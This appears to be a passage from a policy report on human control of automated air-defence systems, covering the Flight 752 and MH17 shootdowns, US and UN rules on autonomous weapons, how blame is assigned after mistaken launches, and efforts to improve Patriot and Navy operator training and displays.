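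The possibility of an override was only one reason the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave for being less worried about Phalanx and Iron Dome. Bode and Watts report that it also said the systems operate within tight limits in relatively controlled environments and target munitions rather than people. The limits and the controlled environments are forms of control in advance, and could justify automatic firing even if the override were useless. But the point about munitions holds only while the system classifies its targets correctly. In 2003, Patriot crews destroyed two aircraft that their screens showed as munitions.

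Another reply is that some engagements go better without a human decision. The best evidence is the F/A-18 case, in which the tactical director's order set off the launch. *Vincennes* is a weaker example because its computer could not identify types of aircraft. An automatic system would have needed a rule for an unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in combat, and a rule written shortly after the attack on *Stark* might have made it fire.

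An armed force could measure whether people improve the results by running the same system through simulations with and without a crew. The simulations would have to include friendly aircraft, airliners and broken equipment in realistic proportions, because a test with only hostile missiles would always favour automatic firing.

Bode and Watts also suggest that the need for speed comes partly from human choices. They describe a self-fulfilling process in which militaries demand faster reactions, automate to achieve them, and then find that people cannot keep up. This is a reasonable warning about upgrades in general, but the attacker chooses how fast an incoming missile flies, and the defender cannot slow it down by refusing to automate.

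### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, at about two in the morning, Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two air bases in Iraq that American and allied forces used. It was retaliating for the American drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected the United States to strike back. It put its air defences on their highest alert and stationed missile units near Tehran's main international airport, but left the airspace over the city open.

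Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off at 06:12. Less than three minutes later, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps fired the first of two missiles from a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range system. All 176 people aboard the airliner died.

The two main accounts of what happened both come from parties that were not neutral. Canada's Transportation Safety Board explains in *Air transportation safety investigation A20F0002* that Iran led the official investigation, as international aviation rules provide, while Canada appointed an expert to review the information Iran released. In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran blamed a series of errors by the operator. Three months later, the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) gave the findings of a team of Canadian officials who had used public sources and classified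 intelligence. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations from Iran. Its team acknowledged that only Iran had full access to the evidence and witnesses.

Both accounts begin with the radar's alignment. A mobile unit measures a target's direction relative to itself, so after each move the crew has to tell the system which way the unit is facing. Iran says the crew got this wrong by 105 degrees. The Government of Canada considers this error likely and consistent with the unit's technical specifications.

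The 105-degree error would have rotated the whole picture around the unit. The airport was to the southeast, at a bearing of roughly 135 degrees. Adding 105 gives 240 degrees, which is southwest, the direction of Iraq. The airliner was flying northwest, at about 315 degrees, but would have appeared to be flying northeast. A plane leaving Tehran's airport would therefore have looked like an object coming from where the operator expected an attack.

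However, the rotation would not have changed the target's height or speed. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the head of the Guards' aerospace force, said afterwards the operator had taken the plane for a cruise missile. The airliner was climbing steadily and flying more slowly than most cruise missiles. An operator who examined these measurements might have doubted the identification, though Hajizadeh said the operator had only ten seconds to decide.

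### Launching without permission

Under Iran's procedures, the operator had to contact a coordination centre, which would help identify the target and decide whether he could fire. OPSGROUP's *UIA Flight 752 Iran military shot down plane after chain of errors* quotes an earlier Iranian report that puts the first launch at 02:44:41 GMT, after the operator had received no response from the centre. The Iranian report also states that an operator who cannot make contact and has no fire command may not fire.

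The Government of Canada knew of no information that contradicted Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval. It thought Iran had probably delegated the authority to fire to a lower level than usual, but that this was very unlikely to include the operator himself. Iranian officials suggested the command system might have been overloaded. The Canadian team found this plausible and saw no evidence that jamming had caused a communications failure.

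On this account, the operator needed the coordination centre's consent to launch. The rules had a safe default, since no answer meant no launch, but the equipment did not prevent the operator from launching without consent.

This complicates the argument about empty authority. The operator seems to have lacked awareness of the situation, may not have known about the alignment error, and had little time. But to hold fire, he only had to follow the rule to treat silence as a refusal. A requirement for consent can therefore protect an aircraft even when the operator has badly misidentified it.

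Such a rule matters most, and is hardest to obey, when a crew believes a cruise missile is seconds away, because the crew may expect to die, or to let others die, if it waits for an answer. An electronic lock that required a code from the centre would have prevented this launch. But it would also have disabled the unit whenever communications failed, and an enemy planning an air strike would try to cut them.

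### The planes that left safely

Nine flights left the same airport that morning before Flight 752. Iran says the misalignment occurred when the unit moved at 04:54. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, notes that four flights took off after this move, between 05:00 and 05:39. Any explanation of the shootdown has to explain why the unit did not fire at them.

Iran answers that the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, so the operator would not have been tracking the earlier planes. The Government of Canada thinks the unit was probably operational immediately after the move, given the level of alert. In that case, the operator would have seen those planes in the wrong place too, and very likely asked the coordination centre about them.

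If Canada's account is right, asking for consent may have protected the earlier flights. But the centre missed several chances to notice that a unit was reporting planes from the wrong direction, and to take the operator off duty until someone had corrected the alignment. Approving or rejecting one target at a time can prevent a mistake without fixing its cause. If Iran's is right, Flight 752 may have been the first departure on which anyone tested the procedure after the move.

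Control in advance also failed. Iran's only protective measure that applied to Flight 752 was to require military approval before a plane could start its engines. According to Iran's *Factual Report*, this was meant to help the air defence network identify civil flights and avoid targeting them by mistake. Air traffic control requested clearance for the flight at 02:22:31 GMT, about 22 minutes before the first launch.

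The measure could work only if the information reached the missile operators. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of the Canadian assessment, notes that Iran's civil-military coordination centre had access to civil radar data and the details of the flight. Iran has not explained how the missile unit was connected to this centre. Part of the military may therefore have known about the plane without the operator knowing.

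The Government of Canada concludes that the shootdown would not have happened if command and control had worked properly. It places most of the responsibility on those who put missiles beside a busy airport without closing the airspace. An order to close the airspace would have protected the plane whatever the operator believed, which supports the view that the most important control often comes before a launch. But command failed here too, so the case doesn't show that command can replace judgement at launch.

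Bode and Watts argue that investigators who blame human error can overlook the part played by automated features. But in this case, the known role of automation is small. A person apparently misaligned the unit, and a person judged the target hostile and chose to fire. The case is better evidence of poor planning and supervision than of a machine taking over people's decisions.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

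A launcher can also work without a wider picture of the airspace. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard. A complete Buk battery includes a separate search radar and a command vehicle, which give its launchers a shared view of the airspace. But each launcher has its own radar and can find and attack a target by itself.

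The Dutch-led international criminal investigation concluded that a single Russian launch vehicle had fired the missile from territory held by Russian-backed separatists. The vehicle's radar covered a much narrower area than a full battery's, and its crew could not use IFF to distinguish an airliner from a Ukrainian military aircraft, because neither would give the friendly reply. The crew could refuse to fire, but had few ways of its own to find out that the target was an airliner. Investigators have not established exactly what the crew believed or who gave the order.

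Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet, and the airliner was flying at 33,000. About 160 airliners crossed the area that day before Ukraine closed the remaining airspace. As with Flight 752, closing the airspace completely would have protected the passengers whether or not a missile crew could identify the aircraft correctly.

### What the rules require

American military officials sometimes promise that a weapon will remain under "positive human control". The phrase has no agreed definition, but usually suggests that a weapon fires only when a person deliberately acts. On this reading, Patriot meets the standard in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode. The standard requires a person to act but does not specify what that person must know first. American airspace doctrine uses "positive control" differently, to mean the electronic identification, tracking and direction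 of aircraft.

The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 uses a different standard, requiring that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can also exercise that judgement when deciding where to use a system, against what and with which settings, so a person does not have to approve each launch.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Hepworth and colleagues note that this is the most commonly cited definition, and other governments have adopted similar ones. The directive's definition includes systems that an operator can override, so it covers Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode.

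Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend against fast or mass attacks are exempt from this review, but not from the general requirements for testing and training. The directive also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

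These requirements address some of the problems behind the earlier shootdowns. Clear feedback on the system's status might have reminded the Patriot director that the batteries were in automatic mode. But the directive does not specify how much time operators must have or how many of the machine's errors they must be able to catch. A system could count as allowing "appropriate" judgement whether its operator had ten minutes or five seconds.

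A government can also avoid the question through its definition of autonomy. Bode and Watts describe how British military doctrine from 2011 and 2017 defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". No existing air defence system could do this, so a British promise not to develop autonomous weapons would not restrict any automatic mode. In 2018 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government align its definition with those of other countries.

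### The United Nations talks

International talks on these weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

The convention's group of government experts has moved away from "meaningful human control" and, according to Hepworth and colleagues, now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new term makes it easier to accept different forms of control for a naval gun facing a missile and a drone searching a town. But it leaves open who decides what is appropriate in each context, which was much of the original disagreement.

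Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the convention's review conference in November 2026. They did not agree on whether the rules should be legally binding. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules relatively soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

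The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Governments gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A binding treaty remains possible, but nobody has a mandate to negotiate one. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity and pointed out that, the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations.

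The effect on existing air defences will depend largely on how the weapons under discussion are defined. Anews describes them as weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention in those functions. This would cover Phalanx and Patriot in automatic mode unless governments wrote an exception or decided that a system aimed at missiles is not a "lethal" weapon.

A covered system might be restricted rather than banned. The ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that proposal, a gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles would probably face restrictions. A system with a learned classifier might be banned if its developers could not show that it behaved predictably enough.

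A definition based on human intervention would also leave out many engagements in which control has failed. The operators who shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 selected their targets and launched the missiles themselves. The definition would exclude Patriot in semi-automatic mode too, because a person approves each launch. A government could take a weapon out of the treaty's scope by adding an approval button, even if operators had time only to press it.

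## Who is held responsible when supervision fails

An approval button also lets investigators hold the operator who pressed it responsible for a mistaken launch. But "responsible" can mean several things. A person causes an outcome if it would not have happened without their actions. A person is answerable for it by role if accounting for it is part of their job, as it is for a ship's captain. A person deserves blame only if they could reasonably have acted better.

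A person can be responsible for a mistaken launch by causing it, by deserving blame for it or by having to answer for it, and often only some of these apply. The Patriot tactical director caused the launch that killed Nathan White, but may deserve little blame if the Army never properly taught him what his order would do. A captain who is asleep when a well-trained crew fires at the wrong aircraft may have done nothing blameworthy but still has to answer for what the crew did.

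### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the cooling water level, and an indirect reading misled the operators. Managers had also ignored a recurring filter fault for weeks. Newspapers mostly reported human error. A presidential commission recognised the wider causes, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

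Rules can produce the same result. Elish explains that an aircraft's autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, no part of the machine has officially malfunctioned, so only the pilot is left to blame. The finding that Aegis had worked as designed put the crew of *Vincennes* in a similar position.

Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. The operators had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had already traced the accidents to the manufacturer by the time they became public.

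Some experimental evidence supports her idea. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about crashes in which a person and a car shared control. When both had made a mistake, participants blamed the driver more than the car.

Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and not about legal liability. Trials and reprimands are therefore only an indirect test of her claim, although she thinks public perceptions can influence official reports and the law.

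### Five engagements compared

| Engagement | The crew | Others involved | The state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | No punishment | A court dismissed claims against the makers of Aegis | The United States paid compensation without admitting liability |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2003 | A board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director | Inquiries criticised training, software and command practice | No international case |
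| Malaysia Airlines 17, 2014 | No trial | A Dutch court convicted three men who helped to obtain and deploy the missile launcher | Two international bodies found against Russia |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | An Iranian court sentenced the missile unit's commander to ten years | Nine other military personnel received shorter sentences | Four countries brought cases against Iran |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Investigators blamed the captain most, and the Navy kept the penalties secret | Investigators also criticised the admiral in charge of the strike group | No international case |

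### Vincennes: errors without punishment

The investigation into *Vincennes* attributed the shootdown to mistakes by the crew, but nobody lost a job over it. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected a proposed letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence. Captain Rogers stayed in command until 1989 and later received the Legion of Merit for his service as the ship's captain.

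The captain's superiors judged him by what they had told him to do. Bode and Watts quote Admiral Crowe, who told a congressional hearing in 1992 that a commanding officer's first responsibility was to the safety of ship and crew. By that standard, a captain who fired because he sincerely believed he was under attack had done his job.

In 1989 Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims. Relatives also sued the American government and several companies that had helped to build Aegis. In 1992 an appeals court dismissed the claims against both, in *Koohi v. United States*, because American law does not allow such claims over combat operations. The court did not decide whether the displays were badly designed.

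Elish's idea only partly fits this case. The official account treated the technology as sound and the people as the source of error, but those people did not suffer for it.

### The Patriot reprimand and hindsight

The Patriot case is closer to what Elish describes. The Army's board of inquiry recommended that a general officer reprimand the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after launch, because it found there had been enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and calls the board's finding an obvious example of hindsight bias. He argues that the crews in both Patriot shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do, and that their commanders had encouraged them to trust the system.

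Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event's outcome was after learning what it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). He gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told the supposed outcome rated it more likely than people who had not, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

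The board knew that the missile had hit a friendly aircraft, so its judgement was open to hindsight bias. Every accident inquiry knows the outcome, so this alone doesn't prove the board wrong. A fairer test would have been to show other tactical directors the same screens, without telling them what happened, and count how many stopped the missile. But if the battalion's data recorders were not working, as Riggs reported, the Army could not have replayed the event accurately. The missing data would also have made it harder for the board to know what the director could have seen.

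Official inquiries criticised the training, the IFF and the data links as well as the director, but the recommended reprimand was for one person. The general in charge of the air defence school also asked Hawley's laboratory to study the human factors.

Hawley regards the shootdowns as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a complex system will eventually produce through unexpected interactions. If Hawley is right, reprimanding one director would have done little to prevent the next one from making a similar mistake.

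### MH17: convictions without the crew

The Dutch criminal case over Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 fits Elish's idea worst, because the four defendants were accused of helping to obtain and deploy the Buk launcher, not of operating it. In November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted Igor Girkin, Sergey Dubinsky and Leonid Kharchenko of murder and of causing the crash, and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted Oleg Pulatov. None of the four attended the trial, and the three convicted men have not served their sentences in the Netherlands.

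The court accepted that the crew might have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft. This did not excuse the defendants, because they were not lawful combatants and had no right to shoot down a military aircraft either. They were therefore liable for the consequences of bringing in the weapon.

In February 2023 the international team reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had approved the supply of the missile system to the separatists. It then suspended its investigation because it did not have enough evidence to prosecute any more suspects, including the crew.

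The cases against Russia over the shootdown of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 did not require anyone to identify the operator. In May 2025, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, found that Russia had violated its duty not to use weapons against civil aircraft. Russia appealed the finding to the International Court of Justice that September. In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible for the shootdown.

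The Dutch prosecutors may have focused on the organisers for practical reasons. They had intercepted phone calls about the launcher's transport, but could not establish who was inside it when it fired. The case still shows that a court can hold people responsible for deploying a weapon without convicting the person who launched it.

### Flight 752: who Iran put on trial

Iranian officials at first denied that a missile had hit Flight 752, then admitted it and quickly attributed it to human error. According to Bode and Watts, General Hajizadeh said that any mistake had been made by "one of our members", while the foreign minister blamed human error during a crisis that he said the United States had caused. Western leaders had already suggested that the shootdown was a mistake, which made it easier for Iran to admit to one.

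A military court in Tehran tried ten members of the armed forces. In April 2023 Iran's judiciary announced that the commander of the missile unit would serve ten years for firing without permission, and that the other nine had received sentences of one to three years. Hajizadeh had publicly accepted full responsibility in 2020, but he did not stand trial and kept his command until Israel killed him in June 2025.

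The case partly fits Elish's pattern, because the man nearest the launch button received the heaviest penalty while those who had left the airspace open kept their posts. But the unit's commander had real control, since he could have obeyed the rule against launching without an answer. He may therefore deserve considerable blame, even if his superiors deserve more. There was also little automation to protect, so the trial shielded senior commanders more than it shielded a technology.

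Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom rejected Iran's handling of the case. In July 2023 they asked the International Court of Justice to rule that Iran had failed both to prevent the shootdown and to properly prosecute those responsible. They brought a separate complaint to ICAO in January 2024. Iran argued that ICAO had no jurisdiction. The ICAO Council rejected this argument in March 2025, and Iran appealed to the Court.

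### Gettysburg: secret penalties

Captain Hodges left command of *Gettysburg* in January 2025, on schedule and under regular circumstances, according to officials cited in *Commander of Navy Ship Involved in F/A-18 Friendly Fire Incident* (2025). The U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) describes a handover after almost two years in the post. Some press accounts state that the Navy "relieved" him, which can sound as though it fired him, but in the Navy each new captain relieves the old one.

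The Navy had not finished its investigation at that point. In its report, it later blamed Hodges most but also found failures above him. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped *Gettysburg* from firing at the second jet. Air Force Times reports that Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's faulty equipment and limited proficiency.

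It is not known whether either admiral faced any consequences. A senior official told reporters that the Navy had taken action against "all the operators involved". The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* quotes the official as saying that the action could range from withdrawing a watch qualification to administrative procedures under military law. The Navy removed the names and penalties from the published report.

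This secrecy may protect junior sailors from public anger, but it also prevents anyone outside the Navy from checking whether the penalties matched the findings or fell mostly on the people nearest the incident. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer USS *Cole* when al-Qaeda attacked it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers needed to know who was held accountable. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset by an apparent lack of accountability and by the lack of action to prevent another incident.

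The report is also weakened by hindsight, because it judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him, and a captain can be unaware of information that is available on his ship. News of the IFF faults had not reached even the people on watch. Whether Hodges deserves blame for this depends partly on whether he had made it easy for sailors to report faults, which the public version does not show.

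### The case for strict responsibility

Navies have traditionally held captains answerable for whatever happens aboard, whether or not they were personally at fault. In 2017, two American destroyers collided with merchant ships, killing 17 sailors. Admiral John Richardson, the head of the Navy, told Congress that the captains had "complete ownership" of the causes, according to ProPublica.

The strongest reason for this rule is that a captain controls many things investigators can hardly see, such as how seriously the crew takes drills and whether a junior sailor dares to report a fault. If the Navy punished only proven negligence, a captain could be safer not knowing that IFF was failing, whereas a captain who will lose command either way has a reason to find out. The rule also ensures that somebody is held responsible when dozens of people each made a small mistake.

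The Navy often applies the rule by removing a captain without first proving fault. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Relieves USS Truxtun Commanding Officer* (2026) announced the removal of a destroyer's captain 11 days after a collision, while the cause was still under investigation. In February 2025, the captain of the carrier *Harry S. Truman* also lost his command after a collision. The Navy removed about 17 commanding officers a year between 2011 and 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *USS Michael Murphy Commander Quietly Relieved Mid-Deployment*. The article adds that removal for "loss of confidence" does not by itself mean that an officer did anything wrong.

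Critics of strict responsibility reply that it cannot correct faults the captain has no power to fix. Suppose a ship has a 2% chance of firing at a friendly aircraft during a deployment, half from poor drills and half from an IFF software fault that affects the whole fleet. The threat of removal may persuade the captain to improve the drills and bring the risk close to 1%. A harsher threat will not bring it much lower, because the captain cannot rewrite the software.

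The boundary is less clear in practice. A captain who knows about a software fault can warn the watch, demand a second check before firing, or report that the ship is not ready. According to TWZ, investigators found that Hodges could have understood and mitigated both the faulty equipment and his crew's lack of proficiency, although earlier decisions "both in and beyond his control" had constrained him. The cut in the joint exercise and the fleet-wide IFF problem were largely outside his control.

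Penalties can also push crews towards a particular mistake. After the attack on *Stark*, the Navy reprimanded Captain Brindel and his tactical action officer, and both left the service. A year later it did not punish Rogers. Brindel's crew had neglected its defences, while Rogers's crew had been in a gunfight, which helps explain the difference. But an officer who compared the two cases could reasonably conclude that firing too late was riskier for a career than firing at the wrong aircraft.

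Punishing a captain should therefore require more evidence than removing one. The Navy can remove a captain on the basis of the role alone, if it makes clear that removal is not a finding of guilt. A reprimand or prosecution implies blame, so it should require proof that the person could have acted better with what he or she knew at the time. ProPublica described the prosecutions after the 2017 collisions as "in shambles", and they illustrate the risk of treating removal and punishment as the same.

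Strict responsibility would also improve safety more if it extended to the people who control the risks that crews do not. For Patriot, these included the officers who decided that a few months of training were enough, and for *Gettysburg*, those who sent the group to war after a two-day exercise. They had more power than the crews to prevent the shootdowns, but none of them is publicly known to have been penalised.

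## What has been tried to give supervisors real control

Since *Vincennes*, the American armed forces have tried changing what crews learn, what their screens show, which steps they carry out and who may order a launch. Helping the next crew recognise a false missile symbol requires a change of this kind rather than a reprimand. Most of these changes take time, either months of a soldier's career or seconds of an engagement, and a delay of seconds can let a missile through.

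In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air defence school, described the problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team recommended training more expert crews and changing the operator's role so that soldiers, not the computer, made the firing decisions. According to Hawley and Mares, the Defense Science Board gave much the same advice. It also wanted exercises to include surprises for the crews.

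### Routine and adaptive expertise

Hawley and colleagues distinguish routine expertise, the ability to run a system well when everything works as it should, from adaptive expertise, the ability to cope when it doesn't. When a missile symbol appears, a crew with routine expertise quickly queries the track by IFF, reports it and readies a launcher, in the right order. A crew with adaptive expertise can do the same, but may also notice that the supposed missile is flying at the speed of a landing jet and open its flight data before going further. Adaptive expertise builds on routine expertise, because an operator who is still working out which button to press has little attention left to notice anything odd about a track.

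To build adaptive expertise, exercises need to mix unfamiliar errors with genuine threats. Replaying the 2003 shootdowns is not enough, because future battles will bring different anomalies, as Hawley and Mares warn. A crew that meets the same false missile in every exercise learns only another drill. It may also learn always to hold fire, which would be disastrous in a real attack.

In 2006 Hawley and colleagues named three obstacles to this kind of training. Soldiers had too little time to train and moved on too soon, the training was poor, and they needed more motivation to develop as air defence professionals.

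### What the Army changed in Patriot

According to Hawley, the Army made several real changes after 2003. He thinks the most important was accepting that the system is sometimes wrong. The Army also built checks on engagement decisions into the chain of command. In training, instructors introduced incidents like the two shootdowns, encouraged trainees to question the computer's classification and showed them how to check it.

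However, the Army did not make training much longer and mostly added new material to old courses. It also kept moving operators on quickly. Hawley was writing in 2017, so the Army may have changed some of this since.

The new training seems to have reached many soldiers but not all. For *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017), Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings asked 20 soldiers from one brigade how often their training had required them to counter wrongly classified tracks. Fourteen answered "often" or "always", three "occasionally" and three "never".

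The Army also developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults that appeared in the war. Hawley and Mares observed a unit preparing to test it in 2005 and 2006. The soldiers completed their scheduled training but missed their performance objectives. The new software still needed expert crews, and the existing training was not producing them.

Hawley adds that mistakes like those of 2003 still happened in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no figures, so the rate may have fallen. But adaptive expertise should help operators handle unscripted events, so these mistakes suggest that the reforms had not gone far enough.

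### The Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer

Graves and colleagues tried to teach expert judgement on an ordinary laptop. Their program shows a series of still radar pictures from a fictional war in the southeastern United States. At each decision point, trainees choose or rank possible actions and mark the information that influenced them. The program compares their answers with the consensus of a panel of Patriot specialists. The later of the five modules have more complicated attacks and give less feedback.

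The 20 soldiers tried all five modules in a single session, and training took an average of 2 hours and 13 minutes. Sixteen were enlisted operators and four were warrant officers. None was a commissioned officer, although commissioned officers often serve as tactical control officers, one of the two jobs the program was designed for.

Average scores fell from 76% in the easiest module to between 42% and 53% in the three hardest. The scores do not show whether anyone learned, because the soldiers did not take equally difficult tests before and after the training. The main evidence of learning comes from a questionnaire at the end, in which 18 soldiers rated what their skills had been before the session and what they were after it. Ratings rose in all 11 areas, and the rise was statistically significant in six, including setting engagement priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft intended.

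The average rating for countering a wrong classification, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale of 0 to 7, but the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. The six significant results are also fragile, because testing 11 areas at once makes a chance finding more likely. None of them would pass a strict correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by 11.

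Graves and colleagues describe no comparison group, so the ratings may partly reflect an expectation that training would help. They acknowledge not knowing whether the soldiers would make better decisions in real operations.

Another difficulty was that the problems had no single correct answer. Some soldiers argued with the specialists' choices, and two became visibly frustrated. A program that scores people by their agreement with specialists could pass on the specialists' mistakes along with their judgement. Graves and colleagues suggest that soldiers discuss the disagreements with an instructor. Using the program this way would be cheap, since it needs only a computer and contains no classified information.

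### What Patriot soldiers say they need

For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked each to rank eight problems by how much they could harm a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked second from last, with 3.0.

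Many soldiers said the Army had stressed the dangers of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply go along with the computer. Their confidence is weak evidence that they would resist it, as the behaviour of Skitka's students showed. More experienced soldiers warned that operators could still rely on the system too much in other ways. For instance, an operator who doesn't know how a maintenance fault affects the radar may have no reason to question a distorted picture.

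The soldiers had taught themselves much of what they knew about the system, particularly during deployments. Vigilance is also hard to practise at home, because crews seldom monitor a screen for long periods before they deploy. On deployment, their shifts typically last 12 to 24 hours.

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training but did not test them. The changes include teaching operators why the system behaves as it does, training crew members in each other's jobs before they deploy, and measuring supervisory skills directly. Evaluators often judge crews by results instead, such as whether the crew destroyed the incoming missile. A crew that approves everything the computer proposes could score well on that measure if the computer makes no mistakes during the exercise.

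### The Navy's display research after Vincennes

The shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655 led the US Navy to fund a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. One panel plotted an aircraft's height and distance over time, so an officer could see at a glance whether it was climbing. Another set out the evidence for and against different explanations of a track.

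The prototype drew on two theories of how experienced people make decisions. In the first, they recognise a situation as similar to one they already know. In the second, they build a story that accounts for the evidence. Either process can lead people to fit new information to a mistaken first impression, as happened aboard *Vincennes*. Conflicting evidence is harder to overlook when it is shown next to the supporting evidence.

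Morrison, Kelly and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert Navy teams in simulated missions (*Implications of Decision Making Research for Decision Support and Displays*, 1998). The teams used their current system either alone or with the prototype. With the prototype, they sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats.

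This evidence is unusually relevant because the participants were experts doing a task close to their own jobs, but eight teams is a small sample. Taking more action against real threats would also help prevent another *Stark* more directly than another *Vincennes*. To show that the display protects airliners, an experiment would have to measure how often teams wrongly engaged harmless aircraft.

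TADMUS also developed training. *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* (Johnston, Paris and Smith, 1999) described a final experiment to test the display and the training together. The full training would have taken about 12.5 hours, so the researchers cut it to 5.5. It included computer lessons on decisions, a short workshop on teamwork, and practice scenarios after which each team discussed its mistakes. The prototype could replay a scenario and pause where the team had gone wrong.

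Johnston and colleagues planned to compare eight six-person teams that had both the display and the training with eight that had neither. The comparison could show whether the combination worked, but not how much each part contributed. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. The researchers had also struggled to get observers to agree on how well a team had performed, which made the results difficult to judge.

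The teamwork workshop, Team Dimensional Training, came closest to use at sea. The Navy refined it under a separate programme to support instructors aboard ships. It is less clear how much of the display reached the fleet. In the experiments, the prototype ran alongside the ship simulator without exchanging data with it, so engineers would still have had to connect it to a working combat system. The display changes that Defense Secretary Carlucci announced in 1988 predated this research.

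### A new screen for Patriot

Patriot's manufacturer has also redesigned the system's display. COTS Journal's *Patriot air and missile defense system upgrading to gamer-style interface* describes an upgrade with three-dimensional pictures, clearer status pages and a search function. The US Army decided in 2018 to install it in all 60 of its Patriot fire units and 15 battalion headquarters, and planned to have the first ones ready in 2022.

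Raytheon claims that its tests showed faster reactions, a lower potential for errors during engagements and shorter training. The article gives no numbers and does not explain what counted as an error. Faster reactions are not always better, as the Tornado shootdown showed.

Clearer status pages could help prevent mode errors like the tactical director's in 2003, but they would help less with a false track, which looks just as convincing in three dimensions. If the Army shortened training because the screen was clearer, crews might find information faster but understand it less well.

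### Decision leverage points

Hawley says Patriot's automatic mode has too few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence part of an automated engagement without taking over all of it. One might let an operator require confirmation for any track near a friendly airfield, or limit automatic fire to one class of target. Patriot already has at least one, the "engage hold" command for a single track.

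Keeping the launchers on standby after the Tornado shootdown was an improvised and crude way to give supervisors control, because they could only block every automatic launch or none. A more precise control would have let the director ready the launchers and still require approval before a launch against the suspicious track.

Selective approval can also take less time than approving everything. In the earlier example, a battery had one minute to fire at 20 missiles, and ten got through because each launch took three seconds and each approval another three. If only three of the 20 tracks look unusual enough to need approval, the computer can fire at the other 17 in 51 seconds. That leaves time to approve and fire at one more, so two missiles get through instead of ten. If the operator can review the three tracks while the computer is firing at the others, none needs to get through.

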